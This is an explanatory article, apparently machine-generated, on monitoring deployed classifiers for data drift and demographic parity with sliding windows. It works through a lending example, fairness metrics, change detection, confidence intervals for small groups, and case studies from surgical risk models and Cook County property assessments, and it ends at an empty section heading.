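# Monitoring deployed classifiers for drift and demographic parity with sliding windows

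## What does it mean to monitor a classifier over a sliding window?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or decline. Most classifiers learn their rules from past cases, and their developers test them on other past cases before release. After release, the operator monitors the classifier by recording its decisions on real cases (its production traffic), computing a statistic from them at regular intervals, and raising an alarm when the statistic leaves its expected range. In sliding-window monitoring, the statistic covers only recent decisions, and old decisions drop out as new ones arrive. The statistic can describe the inputs, the model's accuracy, or how often the model decides in favour of people in different groups.

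### From application to outcome

A lender might use a classifier to decide on personal loans. The features, or X, are the income, existing debts and length of employment that an applicant reports, plus a repayment history from a credit bureau. The model turns these into a score that estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. If the lender sets a threshold of 0.80, an applicant who scores 0.83 gets the loan and one who scores 0.79 is refused. The lender can move the threshold without retraining the model, and approval rates will differ from then on.

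The system then logs the time, an identifier, the features, the score and the decision. The outcome Y, repayment or default, becomes known months later, and only for applicants who received a loan. A lender that makes 500 decisions a day makes 45,000 more in the three months it might wait for a first sign of default. Some research on data streams assumes there is no such delay. In *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, 2023), for example, the true label of each case arrives before the next case does.

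What happens to the log is fairly standard. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial version from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The service captures the inputs and outputs of a running model and files them by the hour. When true labels turn up, the customer uploads them under the same identifiers, and a scheduled job joins the two. Another job computes the chosen metrics, compares them with limits, and alerts an operator if a metric has crossed one. The operator may then repair a data feed, go back to an earlier version or retrain the model. (AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*; existing customers keep it.)

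Before monitoring can start, someone has to define normal behaviour and decide how large a deviation is unacceptable. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and finds that tools largely automate the watching, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. The review also found limited evidence that monitors work, which is a reason for caution about such claims. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

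### The lender's numbers, and demographic parity

Suppose the lender makes 500 decisions a day, 10% of them about applicants from group B and the rest about applicants from group A. Suppose also that it knows each applicant's group, though real lenders often do not. At first it approves 30% of each group, which on an average day means 135 of 450 applicants from group A and 15 of 50 from group B.

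Demographic parity holds when the groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. There are two common ways to express a departure from it:

- Demographic parity gap = approval rate in A − approval rate in B
- Demographic parity ratio = approval rate in B ÷ approval rate in A

The lender starts with a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. If approvals for group B fall to 20% while group A stays at 30%, the gap becomes 0.10 and the ratio 0.67. The same gap can correspond to a quite different ratio, since approval rates of 90% and 80% also produce a gap of 0.10 but a ratio of 0.89. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The gap threshold is a research convention, and the ratio threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance. Neither is a legal standard for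 lending.

Definitions of the demographic parity difference vary, and the choice affects what an unattended monitor can detect. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, defines it as the highest group rate minus the lowest. This works for any number of groups but is never negative, so it stays the same if a model goes from favouring group A by five points to favouring group B by five points. A signed gap would show the reversal. Which output is favourable also matters. Narla's two lending models predict default, so a positive prediction is unfavourable to the applicant, and a ratio above 1 is the concern.

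Equalized odds, the other common measure, compares error rates across groups. It is met when the model approves the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Measuring it therefore requires outcomes, whereas measuring demographic parity requires only the model's decisions and each applicant's group.

That makes demographic parity convenient to monitor, because the lender can compute it the same evening. But it doesn't account for whether applicants would repay. The same gap can open because the model treats similar people differently or because the two groups of applicants have come to differ in income or debt.

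### Why one test before release does not settle the matter

The result of a pre-release test depends on both the model and the sample of cases. If the lender tests its classifier on last year's applications and finds equal approval rates, it has learned how the model treats last year's applicants. The model determines the outcome for an applicant with a given set of features, but not who applies next year.

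Narla gives a hypothetical example from lending. A credit model passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, the lender retrains it or starts to serve a different regional mix of applicants, and the fairness gap widens past the level that would have blocked the launch. Overall accuracy holds steady, so the business dashboard shows nothing unusual. Each of these steps is ordinary, and a more careful audit at launch would not have helped.

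Official guidance takes much the same view. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. They focus mainly on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning as well. For banks, the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as generally preceding first use, and ongoing monitoring as a separate activity that checks whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change.

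### Why recent decisions, and which ones

The simplest monitor would keep a running approval rate for each group since release. Its weakness is that the longer the model runs, the less each new decision changes the rate. If a group's average over its first t − 1 decisions is m, and the next decision is x (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the new average is m + (x − m)/t, so a single decision can change the average by at most 1/t. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) state this bound in *Algorithmic Fairness* as a lemma about sequences of coin tosses.

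Suppose the lender's approval rate for group B falls from 30% to 20% after 200 days, when the log holds 10,000 decisions about group B. Thirty days later, the true gap is 10 points, but the gap in the lifetime figures is only about 1.3 points. The lifetime gap takes another 170 days to reach five points. If the same fall had come after only 20 days, the lifetime gap would have reached five points within the next 20 days.

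One response is to give older readings less weight. Wang and colleagues do this with a decay factor, but they smooth a rate that covers all decisions since the start, so most of the sluggishness remains. A sliding window discards old decisions altogether. *Succinct Sampling on Streams* credits the sliding-window model to Babcock, Babu, Datar, Motwani and Widom, and describes it as dividing the stream into active and expired elements.

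The window can have a fixed number of decisions or a fixed length of time. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (Khani and Assent, 2026) defines both. A count-based window holds the N most recent items, so each arrival pushes out the oldest. A time-based window holds everything from a trailing interval, so the number of items in it varies. At a steady 500 decisions a day, the last 15,000 decisions and the last 30 days cover the same data. If volume then drops to 100 decisions a day for two weeks, the 30-day window holds only 9,400 decisions, while the 15,000-decision window reaches back 41 days. The lender therefore has to choose between a statistic whose precision varies with volume and one that covers a varying length of time.

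A sliding window also lags, but the lag is no longer than the window itself. Ten days after group B's approval rate drops by 10 points, only a third of a 30-day window reflects the change, so the measured gap is about 3.3 points. After 30 days it is the full 10 points, apart from random variation, however long the model has been in service. Successive 15,000-decision windows also share 14,999 decisions, so a second high reading right after the first adds almost no evidence.

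Cano and colleagues distinguish the average over a whole history from current fairness, meaning the underlying rate at this moment. The lender can count past approvals exactly but can only estimate the current rate. Estimating it from a window assumes that the rate has not changed much within that window.

### What can change

A monitor detects changes in traffic by comparing the current window with a reference window. The reference window is a stretch of data that the operator treats as normal, such as the lender's first month of decisions after release. The two windows may differ in several ways.

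| Term | What changes | At the lender | When the lender can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | A new advertising campaign brings in younger applicants with short credit histories | The same day, from the features |
| Label shift | P(Y), the overall share of each outcome | A recession raises the share of applicants who would default | Months later, from repayments |
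| Concept drift | P(Y\|X), the outcome for given inputs | Rents rise, and people with the same income and debts default more often | Months later, from repayments |

Nigenda and colleagues give two cases from lending. In the first, a financial institution made age optional on its loan application, so a feature that had always been present in training began to go missing, which is data drift. In the second, mortgage rates fell, so the same income could support a larger loan, and a model trained when rates were higher turned down too many applicants. This is concept drift, because the relationship between applicants' figures and the correct decision had changed.

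Papers use these terms differently. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for drift detection, uses "data drift" and "concept drift" as in the table. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) calls a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift" or "virtual drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which covers all three rows of the table. The narrow sense of "concept drift" is more useful for monitoring because it separates what the lender can check today from what it must wait for.

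Fairness drift is a change after deployment in a measured difference between groups. It can accompany any of these shifts, and moving the threshold can also cause it even when the traffic has not changed.

### False alarms and delay

Measured approval rates vary by chance even when nothing changes. If the true approval rate for group B is 30% and 50 of its members apply each day, the lender will approve ten or fewer of them, a rate of 20% or less, on about one day in thirteen. If the lender raised an alarm each time this happened by chance, those would be false alarms, meaning alarms raised when nothing relevant has changed. The opposite problem is detection delay, the number of decisions between a real change and the alarm it causes. If approvals for group B fall on Monday morning and the alarm comes on Friday morning, the delay is 2,000 decisions, about 200 of them for group B.

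Detecting changes sooner tends to produce more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a step too small to see by eye. CUSUM, the detector it uses, adds up evidence of a change and restarts from zero whenever the sum turns negative. With an alarm threshold of 2, CUSUM catches the change 60 observations after it happens. A threshold of 1 would catch it sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112 of the same series.

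### Too large, or different from before?

A monitor of the demographic parity gap can test whether the gap is above a tolerated level or whether it has changed. The two tests can easily disagree. A lender whose gap has stood at 0.12 since release fails a level test with a limit of 0.10 but passes a change test every month. If the gap instead rises from 0 to 0.06, the change test should eventually raise an alarm, while the level test will not. A change test also treats its reference window as normal, so it won't detect a problem that was already present then. A level test doesn't need a reference window, but someone has to choose its limit on grounds other than statistics.

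AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes a level test. Every two days, the service computes the gap from those two days' decisions and puts a confidence interval around it, because a small window can give a high or low value by chance. With an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1, it issues an alert only if the whole interval lies outside that range, so a reading of 0.12 may pass without an alert. An overlap means only that the data don't rule out a true gap within the range, not that the true gap is likely there, as AWS interprets it. With few decisions about group B, the data may not rule out much.

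The same detector can test for a change or for a breach of a fixed limit. CUSUM is a classic tool for finding changes, but Narla uses it with a fixed limit. At each reading, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 (the 0.1 convention plus a small slack), and it alerts when the sum passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each time and triggers an alert at the third reading. If a model never met the convention, the sum starts to grow at deployment. If the model met it and later regressed, the sum grows only once the regression is under way. Narla could tell these two cases apart in simulated data. But a gap that rose from 0 to 0.09 and stayed there would never add to the sum.

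## Why can a model's fairness change when the model does not?

A group's approval rate is the average of the model's decisions over that group's applicants, so common sets of features count for more than rare ones:

- Approval rate of group g = sum over all x of P(x | g) × d(x)
- Demographic parity gap = sum over all x of [P(x | A) − P(x | B)] × d(x)

Here x is one set of features, P(x | g) is the share of group g's applicants who have it, and d(x) is 1 if the model approves such an applicant and 0 if it refuses. For a frozen model with a fixed threshold, d(x) never changes, so the gap can change only if the mix of features changes in at least one group. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this result that covers many measures of disparity. The formula doesn't include the relative size of the groups,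 so if group B grew from 10% to 20% of applicants with the same mix of features, the gap would stay the same.

A change in features doesn't always change the gap between the groups' approval rates. If applicants the model already approves start to earn more, no decision changes. And if both groups' approval rates fall by the same amount, the gap stays the same.

### A fall in income in one group

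Suppose the lender's model approves 50% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income applicants, and approval within each income band depends on debts and repayment history. Half of each group has a high income, so each group's approval rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. Now suppose the only change is that the high-income share of group B falls to 25%, perhaps because a large employer closes or because the lender starts to advertise in a poorer district.

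| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-income share of group B | 50% | 25% |
| Approvals in group B per day | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Approval rate, group B | 30% | 20% |
| Approval rate, group A | 30% | 30% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| High-income share of all applicants | 50% | 47.5% |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 30% | 29% |

The lender now approves 145 loans a day instead of 150, which is well within ordinary daily variation. Within each income band, the model still approves both groups at the same rate. If the high-income share had fallen to 25% in both groups, the lender would have approved 50 fewer loans a day and the gap would have stayed at zero. So the size of a change in the pooled data does not show how much the gap has changed.

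Experiments also show that the size of the drift is a poor guide to its effect on fairness. *Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 algorithms, seven of them designed to be fair, on five datasets from education, finance, employment and criminal justice. Changes in the inputs seriously worsened fairness in several cases, but neither the size nor the direction of the drift correlated with the resulting unfairness. The formula suggests a reason, at least for demographic parity. A general measure of drift includes every change in the features, but only changes that move people across the threshold affect the gap.

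Chen and colleagues show that the new gap is at most the old gap plus, for each group, the square root of r(1 − r)V, where r is the group's old approval rate and V measures how unevenly its mix of applicants has changed. Each set of features has a ratio of its new share of the group to its old share, and V is the variance of that ratio over the group's old applicants. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for high-income members of group B and 1.5 for low-income members, so V is 0.25. The bound is then about 0.23, while the actual gap is 0.10. The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst possible model, which approves exactly the kinds of applicants that have become scarcer. It is widest for models that approve about half of a group, because r(1 − r) is largest when r is 50%.

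The operator can cause this kind of shift without changing the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In a typical month of its first year, there was one true case for every 19 patients flagged. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader population, and the number flagged per true case rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it was 22. Applicants can also react to the model. Chen and colleagues note that people who want loans may change their features or stop applying. If one group can do this more easily than the other, the gap between them changes.

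### When outcomes change instead

Concept drift by itself does not change the parity gap, because the formula does not include Y. It can still do a lot of damage. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants from group B would repay, and the model approves 270 of them and 30 of the 400 who would default. It then approves 300 applicants in total, and 64% of its decisions are correct. Group A has the same rates.

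Now rents rise in the districts where most of group B lives. Sixty of the approved applicants who would have repaid now default, although their recorded features are the same as before. The model still approves 300 people in group B, so the gap in approval rates is still zero. But 90 of those 300 loans now default instead of 30, and the share of correct decisions in the group falls to 58%. Equalized odds no longer holds, because the model approves 39% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in group B, compared with 45% and 7.5% in group A. If rents had risen equally for both groups, accuracy would have fallen in both, and equalized odds could still have held.

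Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the mirror image, a form of label shift. The share of people who would repay changes within a group, but repayers look the way repayers always did, and so do defaulters. The error rates then stay exactly where they were, since each one is an average over repayers alone or defaulters alone. The approval rate does move:

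- Approval rate = (share who would repay × approval rate among repayers) + (share who would default × approval rate among defaulters)

Group B's approval rate starts at 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 7.5% = 30%. If a recession cuts the share who would repay from 60% to 40%, the approval rate drops to 22.5%, which opens a gap of 0.075 even though equalized odds still holds exactly. This is consistent with the first formula because fewer members of group B now have the features of a typical repayer, so the group's inputs have changed too.

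The better the model separates repayers from defaulters, the more the approval rate moves. Here the model's approval rate is 37.5 points higher for repayers than for defaulters, so a fall of 20 points in the share who would repay lowers the overall approval rate by 7.5 points. The drop would have been the full 20 points with a perfect model and zero with one that approved people at random. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with any ability to separate the two cannot meet demographic parity both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out. Their result assumes that repayers and defaulters keep their old profiles, which might not hold in a real recession. For example, people who still repay may have run down their savings.

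| Change within group B | Parity gap | Error rates in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift: the mix of features changes, outcomes for given features do not | Usually moves | Usually move |
| Concept drift: outcomes for given features change, the mix does not | Does not move | Usually move |
| Label shift: the share who would repay changes, the profiles of repayers and defaulters do not | Moves, unless the model is uninformative | Do not move |

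### Parity gaps over several years

The arithmetic shows that the gap can move, but not how often it does. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt, is the best evidence that it may not move much. They trained a model on US-wide census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the parity gap stayed essentially constant. Versions they had adjusted to meet demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018.

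Location mattered much more than time. A model trained in one state varied substantially in both accuracy and parity gap across the other 49, and one that met parity in its own state could fail it elsewhere. For a lender, expanding into a new region may therefore be riskier than another year of business in the old one. A national figure can also hide local changes. Chen and colleagues used the same census source but trained separate models for individual states and compared women with men. In one of their examples, reusing a 2014 model on 2018 data increased the parity gap.

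Neither experiment involved a deployed model, and the years from 2014 to 2018 did not include a recession. Lending data may behave differently. Deho and colleagues cite an earlier study of banking data in which three fairness algorithms no longer satisfied demographic parity one year after deployment, once the data had drifted for certain groups.

### Ten years of surgical risk models

The longest record comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), in which Davis, Dorn and colleagues used 1,739,666 surgical cases from hospitals and clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They kept one version of each model frozen and recalibrated another whenever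 a drift detector called ADWIN signalled that the model's predicted risks had become less reliable for patients as a whole.

In the 2013 test data, accuracy was already higher for women than for men, by 12.5 points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. Women had fewer of these outcomes, so a shared threshold would be expected to produce some difference. All three gaps grew in the frozen models. The frozen pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients, and the size of that gap grew too. Since the model had begun 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, this implies that it became more accurate for white patients. The readmission model got worse overall, but its gaps by race held steady.

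Updating the models had mixed effects:

- For readmission, it brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size.
- For death, it slowed the growth of that gap without fully reversing it.
- For pneumonia, it improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.
- Also for pneumonia, it left a wider gap between women and men in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. In the frozen model, calibration had worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap had narrowed. The updates helped men more and opened it again.

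Men accounted for 91% of the cases, so an update aimed at the whole population was mostly an update for men.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 but did not correct for their many comparisons. They describe the later changes mainly through trends and p-values. With this many cases, a small change can be statistically significant, so a hospital can't tell from a p-value whether the change mattered to patients.

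They also measured gaps in performance, not demographic parity, but for pneumonia the two are probably close. Only about 2% of patients developed it, so nearly everyone the model flagged was a false positive, and the share flagged in each group was almost the same as the group's false positive rate. The false positive rate rose faster among Black patients, so the gap in flagging rates very likely changed too.

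Retraining on a longer history can also make a model less fair. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) predicted whether students would stay enrolled, using 12 years of records from 23 US community colleges. Adding older data to the training set reduced fairness when marginalized groups' data had shifted differently from their peers' data. This evidence is indirect because they varied the training data and did not follow a frozen model.

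### Frozen property values in Cook County

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies a case in which the outputs stayed fixed. Cook County, Illinois, assesses each home's value for property tax and normally keeps that value for three years. The tax is fair, in Liu's terms, if homes of equal market value receive equal assessments. To test this, Liu divides each home's assessed value by its sale price and measures how the ratio changes as the price rises, on a log scale. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same ratio, while a negative slope means that the county over-assesses cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

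In the county's southern suburbs, the slope went from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 in 2020, even though the 2017 values were still in force. A home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower in 2017 and about 23% lower in 2020. The slope changed because resale prices rose faster in cheaper neighborhoods. They rose by 11 to 16% a year in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and never by more than 10% a year in the most expensive fifth, so the fixed assessments of cheap homes became less excessive.

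The two slopes have standard errors of about 0.06, so a change of 0.08 is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger for the part of the slope that reflects differences between neighborhoods, which went from −0.23 to −0.05. Uneven price growth should affect that part.

The 2017 values came from an older system of regressions and manual adjustments. The county later replaced it with a machine-learned model. Under that model's frozen values, the slope worsened from −0.20 to −0.26 in Chicago between 2021 and 2024, and from −0.21 to −0.30 in the northern suburbs between 2022 and 2025. Liu reports eight such cycles, and in the other five the slope moved by less than 0.05.

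This model estimates home values instead of classifying, so it has no approval rate to compare. The slope measures its error against later sale prices, and the case resembles concept drift more than data drift because similar homes came to sell for different amounts than before. A monitor that tracked only the assessed values, as a parity monitor tracks only decisions, would have detected no change.

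### How common is fairness drift?

Two case studies can't show how often a fixed model's fairness changes. Researchers could study the veterans' health system and Cook County because both have unusually long and complete records, and neither was chosen at random from the systems now in use. Liu observed a single housing market. The two cases do show that performance gaps can widen or narrow over several years while a model or its outputs stay fixed. Neither tracked demographic parity, and the evidence on parity is mixed, with stable results in the national census data and banking models that failed within a year. Estimating how often parity drifts would require records from many deployed classifiers, including those that didn't drift, whose records are the least likely to be published.

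## How precisely can one window measure demographic parity?

A window gives only an estimate of the underlying gap, because approval rates vary by chance. If the window holds n_A decisions about group A and n_B about group B, with approval rates r_A and r_B, then:

- Estimated gap = r_A − r_B
- Standard error = √[r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B]

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, a distance called the 95% margin. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that the estimate's distribution approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows.

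Suppose the lender uses a window of 1,000 decisions (two days), 900 about group A and 100 about group B. If the true approval rate is 30% in both groups, the two terms under the root are 0.21/900 = 0.0002 and 0.21/100 = 0.0021. The standard error is 0.048 and the margin is 0.095, so a lender with no true gap would often measure a gap of several percentage points in either direction.

Group B accounts for 90% of that variance. Unlimited data on group A would cut the margin only to 0.090, while another 100 decisions about group B would cut it to 0.070. For the same reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) gives the sample size for a parity audit as a minimum for the smaller group.

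| Window | Decisions | About group B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 50 | 0.134 |
| 2 days | 1,000 | 100 | 0.095 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 350 | 0.051 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 1,500 | 0.024 |
| 45 days | 22,400 | 2,240 | 0.020 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many decisions. The lender needs 22,400 decisions for a margin of 0.02, but about 8,100 would be enough if the two groups were the same size. A 45-day window takes 45 days to fully reflect a change.

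A window can miss a gap larger than its margin. If approvals for group B fell to 20%, a two-day interval would exclude zero only about two-thirds of the time. A level test requires a larger measured gap. If the lender raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies above 0.10, as in the AWS test, the gap measured over two days has to reach about 0.17.

### Small counts and linked decisions

The standard error formula uses the measured approval rates, so it can understate the uncertainty when a group is very small. If the lender refuses all eight applicants from some subgroup, the measured rate and its standard error are both 0, even though eight applicants are too few to establish the true rate. In census data, Ferrara and colleagues found a group of two people for which the formula gave a 95% interval of −0.204 to −0.192 for the gap. A Bayesian interval for the same two people ran from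 −0.190 to 0.488.

Two kinds of interval handle small counts better:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is statistically compatible with the observed count, judging each rate by its own standard error. For zero approvals out of eight, it runs from 0 to 32%.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible rates, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, the result is the same as adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to a Beta distribution. For zero out of eight, it runs from 0.3% to 34%.

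Both still allow for a true rate of 30%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on simulated pass-or-fail data with known true rates. At 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also fell short of 95%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well. For a gap between two groups, the paper recommends drawing many pairs of rates from the groups' Bayesian distributions, subtracting one rate from the other in each pair, and keeping the middle 95% of the differences.

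None of these intervals is reliable if the decisions are linked. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) divide the stream into independent trials before estimating any rates, which is not easy. Suppose brokers send the lender batches of ten applicants from the same group, and decisions within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the two-day margin rises from 0.095 to 0.13.

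### The ratio

The four-fifths rule uses the ratio r_B/r_A. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a log scale:

- Standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − r_A)/(r_A n_A) + (1 − r_B)/(r_B n_B)]

The approval rates are now in the denominators, so the ratio becomes less stable as approvals become rarer. The gap does the opposite. This is what a lender with equal true rates would see in a two-day window:

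| True approval rate in both groups | 95% of measured gaps | 95% of measured ratios | Windows with a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.095 to 0.095 | 0.73 to 1.37 | About 1 in 10 |
| 3% | −0.035 to 0.035 | 0.31 to 3.2 | About 4 in 10 |

At a 3% rate, the lender expects three approvals in group B, and one more or one fewer changes the ratio by about a third. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) gives a symmetric interval for the ratio that is valid in large samples. In this example, its lower end would be below zero, which is impossible for a ratio, so computing the interval on the log scale is safer.

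Greenberg (1979) showed in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* that the rule can often find a disparity where none exists and miss one that does. The rule's text anticipates part of this problem. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), allows that a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, it also allows evidence from a longer period. (The EEOC plans to rescind parts of these guidelines, according to the National Law Review.)

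*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If both groups' true approval rates are 30%, this would reduce the lender's false findings against group B from about one window in ten to one in forty. But at a 3% rate, the combined test has almost no power. If the lender approved 27 of 900 applicants from group A and none of 100 from group B, the difference would be only 1.76 standard errors, so the lender would need a longer window to detect such a disparity.

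### Minimum sizes and smoothing

Many monitors ignore groups below a minimum size. Ferrara and colleagues use the usual formula when each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, and the Bayesian interval otherwise. The lender's two-day window is at this limit, with about 30 approvals in group B. The exact cut-off hardly mattered in Ferrara and colleagues' census data. Across all groups and test samples, they found 1,159 violations with a minimum of 1, 1,098 with a minimum of 10 and 1,097 with a minimum of 30.

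A group below a certain size cannot show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable decision, the group needs at least 35 members. At that rate, the chance that all 35 get unfavourable decisions is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, the usual cut-off for each side of a two-sided 5% test. For the lender, which refuses 70% of applicants, the same calculation gives a minimum of 11 applicants.

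A minimum group size that is too high can hide a well-measured disparity. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, tested a monitoring service on census data and found a gap of 0.330 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates of favourable predictions. Raising the minimum to 500 people removed two groups and reduced the gap to 0.288. Yang describes the removed groups as noisy, but one had 311 members and a rate of 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so its low rate was very unlikely to be due to chance.

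Smoothing keeps small groups in the analysis by moving their measured rates towards an expected value. If the lender gives its old 30% rate the weight of 20 imaginary decisions, zero approvals out of eight becomes 6 out of 28, or 21%. This helps when estimating a stable rate, but it makes changes harder to detect. If group B's measured rate falls to 20% in a two-day window, the smoothed rate is 22%, so smoothing hides part of the fall, though it hides less as the window grows.

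The expected value can also come from other groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested several versions. One of them, empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

- Smoothed rate = overall rate + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (group's measured rate − overall rate)

Here τ² is the variance of true rates between groups, and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's measured rate. Suppose the overall rate is 30% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by five points, so τ is 0.05. A group with 25 decisions and a measured rate of 10% keeps 23% of its distance from the overall rate, so its smoothed rate is 25%. With 1,000 decisions, it would keep 92%, and its smoothed rate would be 12%.

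In hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that smoothed estimates were much more accurate than separate ones, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. But this accuracy is an average over groups, and a small group that the model does treat differently will look more ordinary than it is. Their preferred method, a regression that draws on data from groups sharing an age band, race or gender, also provides confidence intervals. These were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

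### The largest gap among many groups

With more than two groups, many tools report the highest rate minus the lowest. This figure is biased upwards, because it picks out whichever group was luckiest and whichever was unluckiest. Suppose the lender divides 5,000 decisions, or ten days, equally among several groups, all with a true approval rate of 30%. The true largest gap is zero, but the average measured one is not:

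| Groups | Decisions per group | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.108 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.206 |

With 20 groups, the measured gap in an average window would exceed the 0.10 convention even if the true gap were zero. This upward bias also occurs with two groups if the monitor uses the absolute value of the gap. In the lender's two-day window, when the true gap is zero, the signed gap averages zero but the absolute gap averages 0.039.

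Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, ran a similar simulation, dividing 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries of disparity they examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance between groups, were too high on average. The variance is the easiest to correct, because its expected value is the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance therefore gives an estimate of the true variance. For the lender's 20 groups, the amount to subtract is 0.21/250 = 0.00084.

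The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because resampling adds a second layer of chance variation. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the standard 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 attempts. After they corrected for both layers, the interval contained zero more than 99% of the time. The same effect appears in Yang's service, where the largest gap among three groups was 0.010 but averaged 0.024 across bootstrap samples, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.054. Such an interval almost always excludes zero, because the largest gap can't be negative.

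Intersectional groups, such as women over 60 in group B, make both problems worse because they are numerous and small. In Herlihy and colleagues' sample of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Combining gender, age and race produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 members. The 45-day window measures the overall gap to within 0.02, but if the lender split group B into eight equal subgroups, it would measure each subgroup's gap from group A only to within 0.054. Measuring one subgroup's gap to within 0.02 would take nearly 11 months.

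One response is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, which reduces the influence of noisy small groups. But this also reduces a gap of 0.10 to 0.001 in a group with a 1% share. When Ferrara and colleagues applied this measure to two standard datasets, no single cut-off could separate the statistically significant disparities from the rest. Under their own test, however, a gap too small to matter can still be significant if the group is very large. A better approach is to report each group's gap with its interval and compare that interval with a tolerated level.

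### Traffic that varies by hour or season

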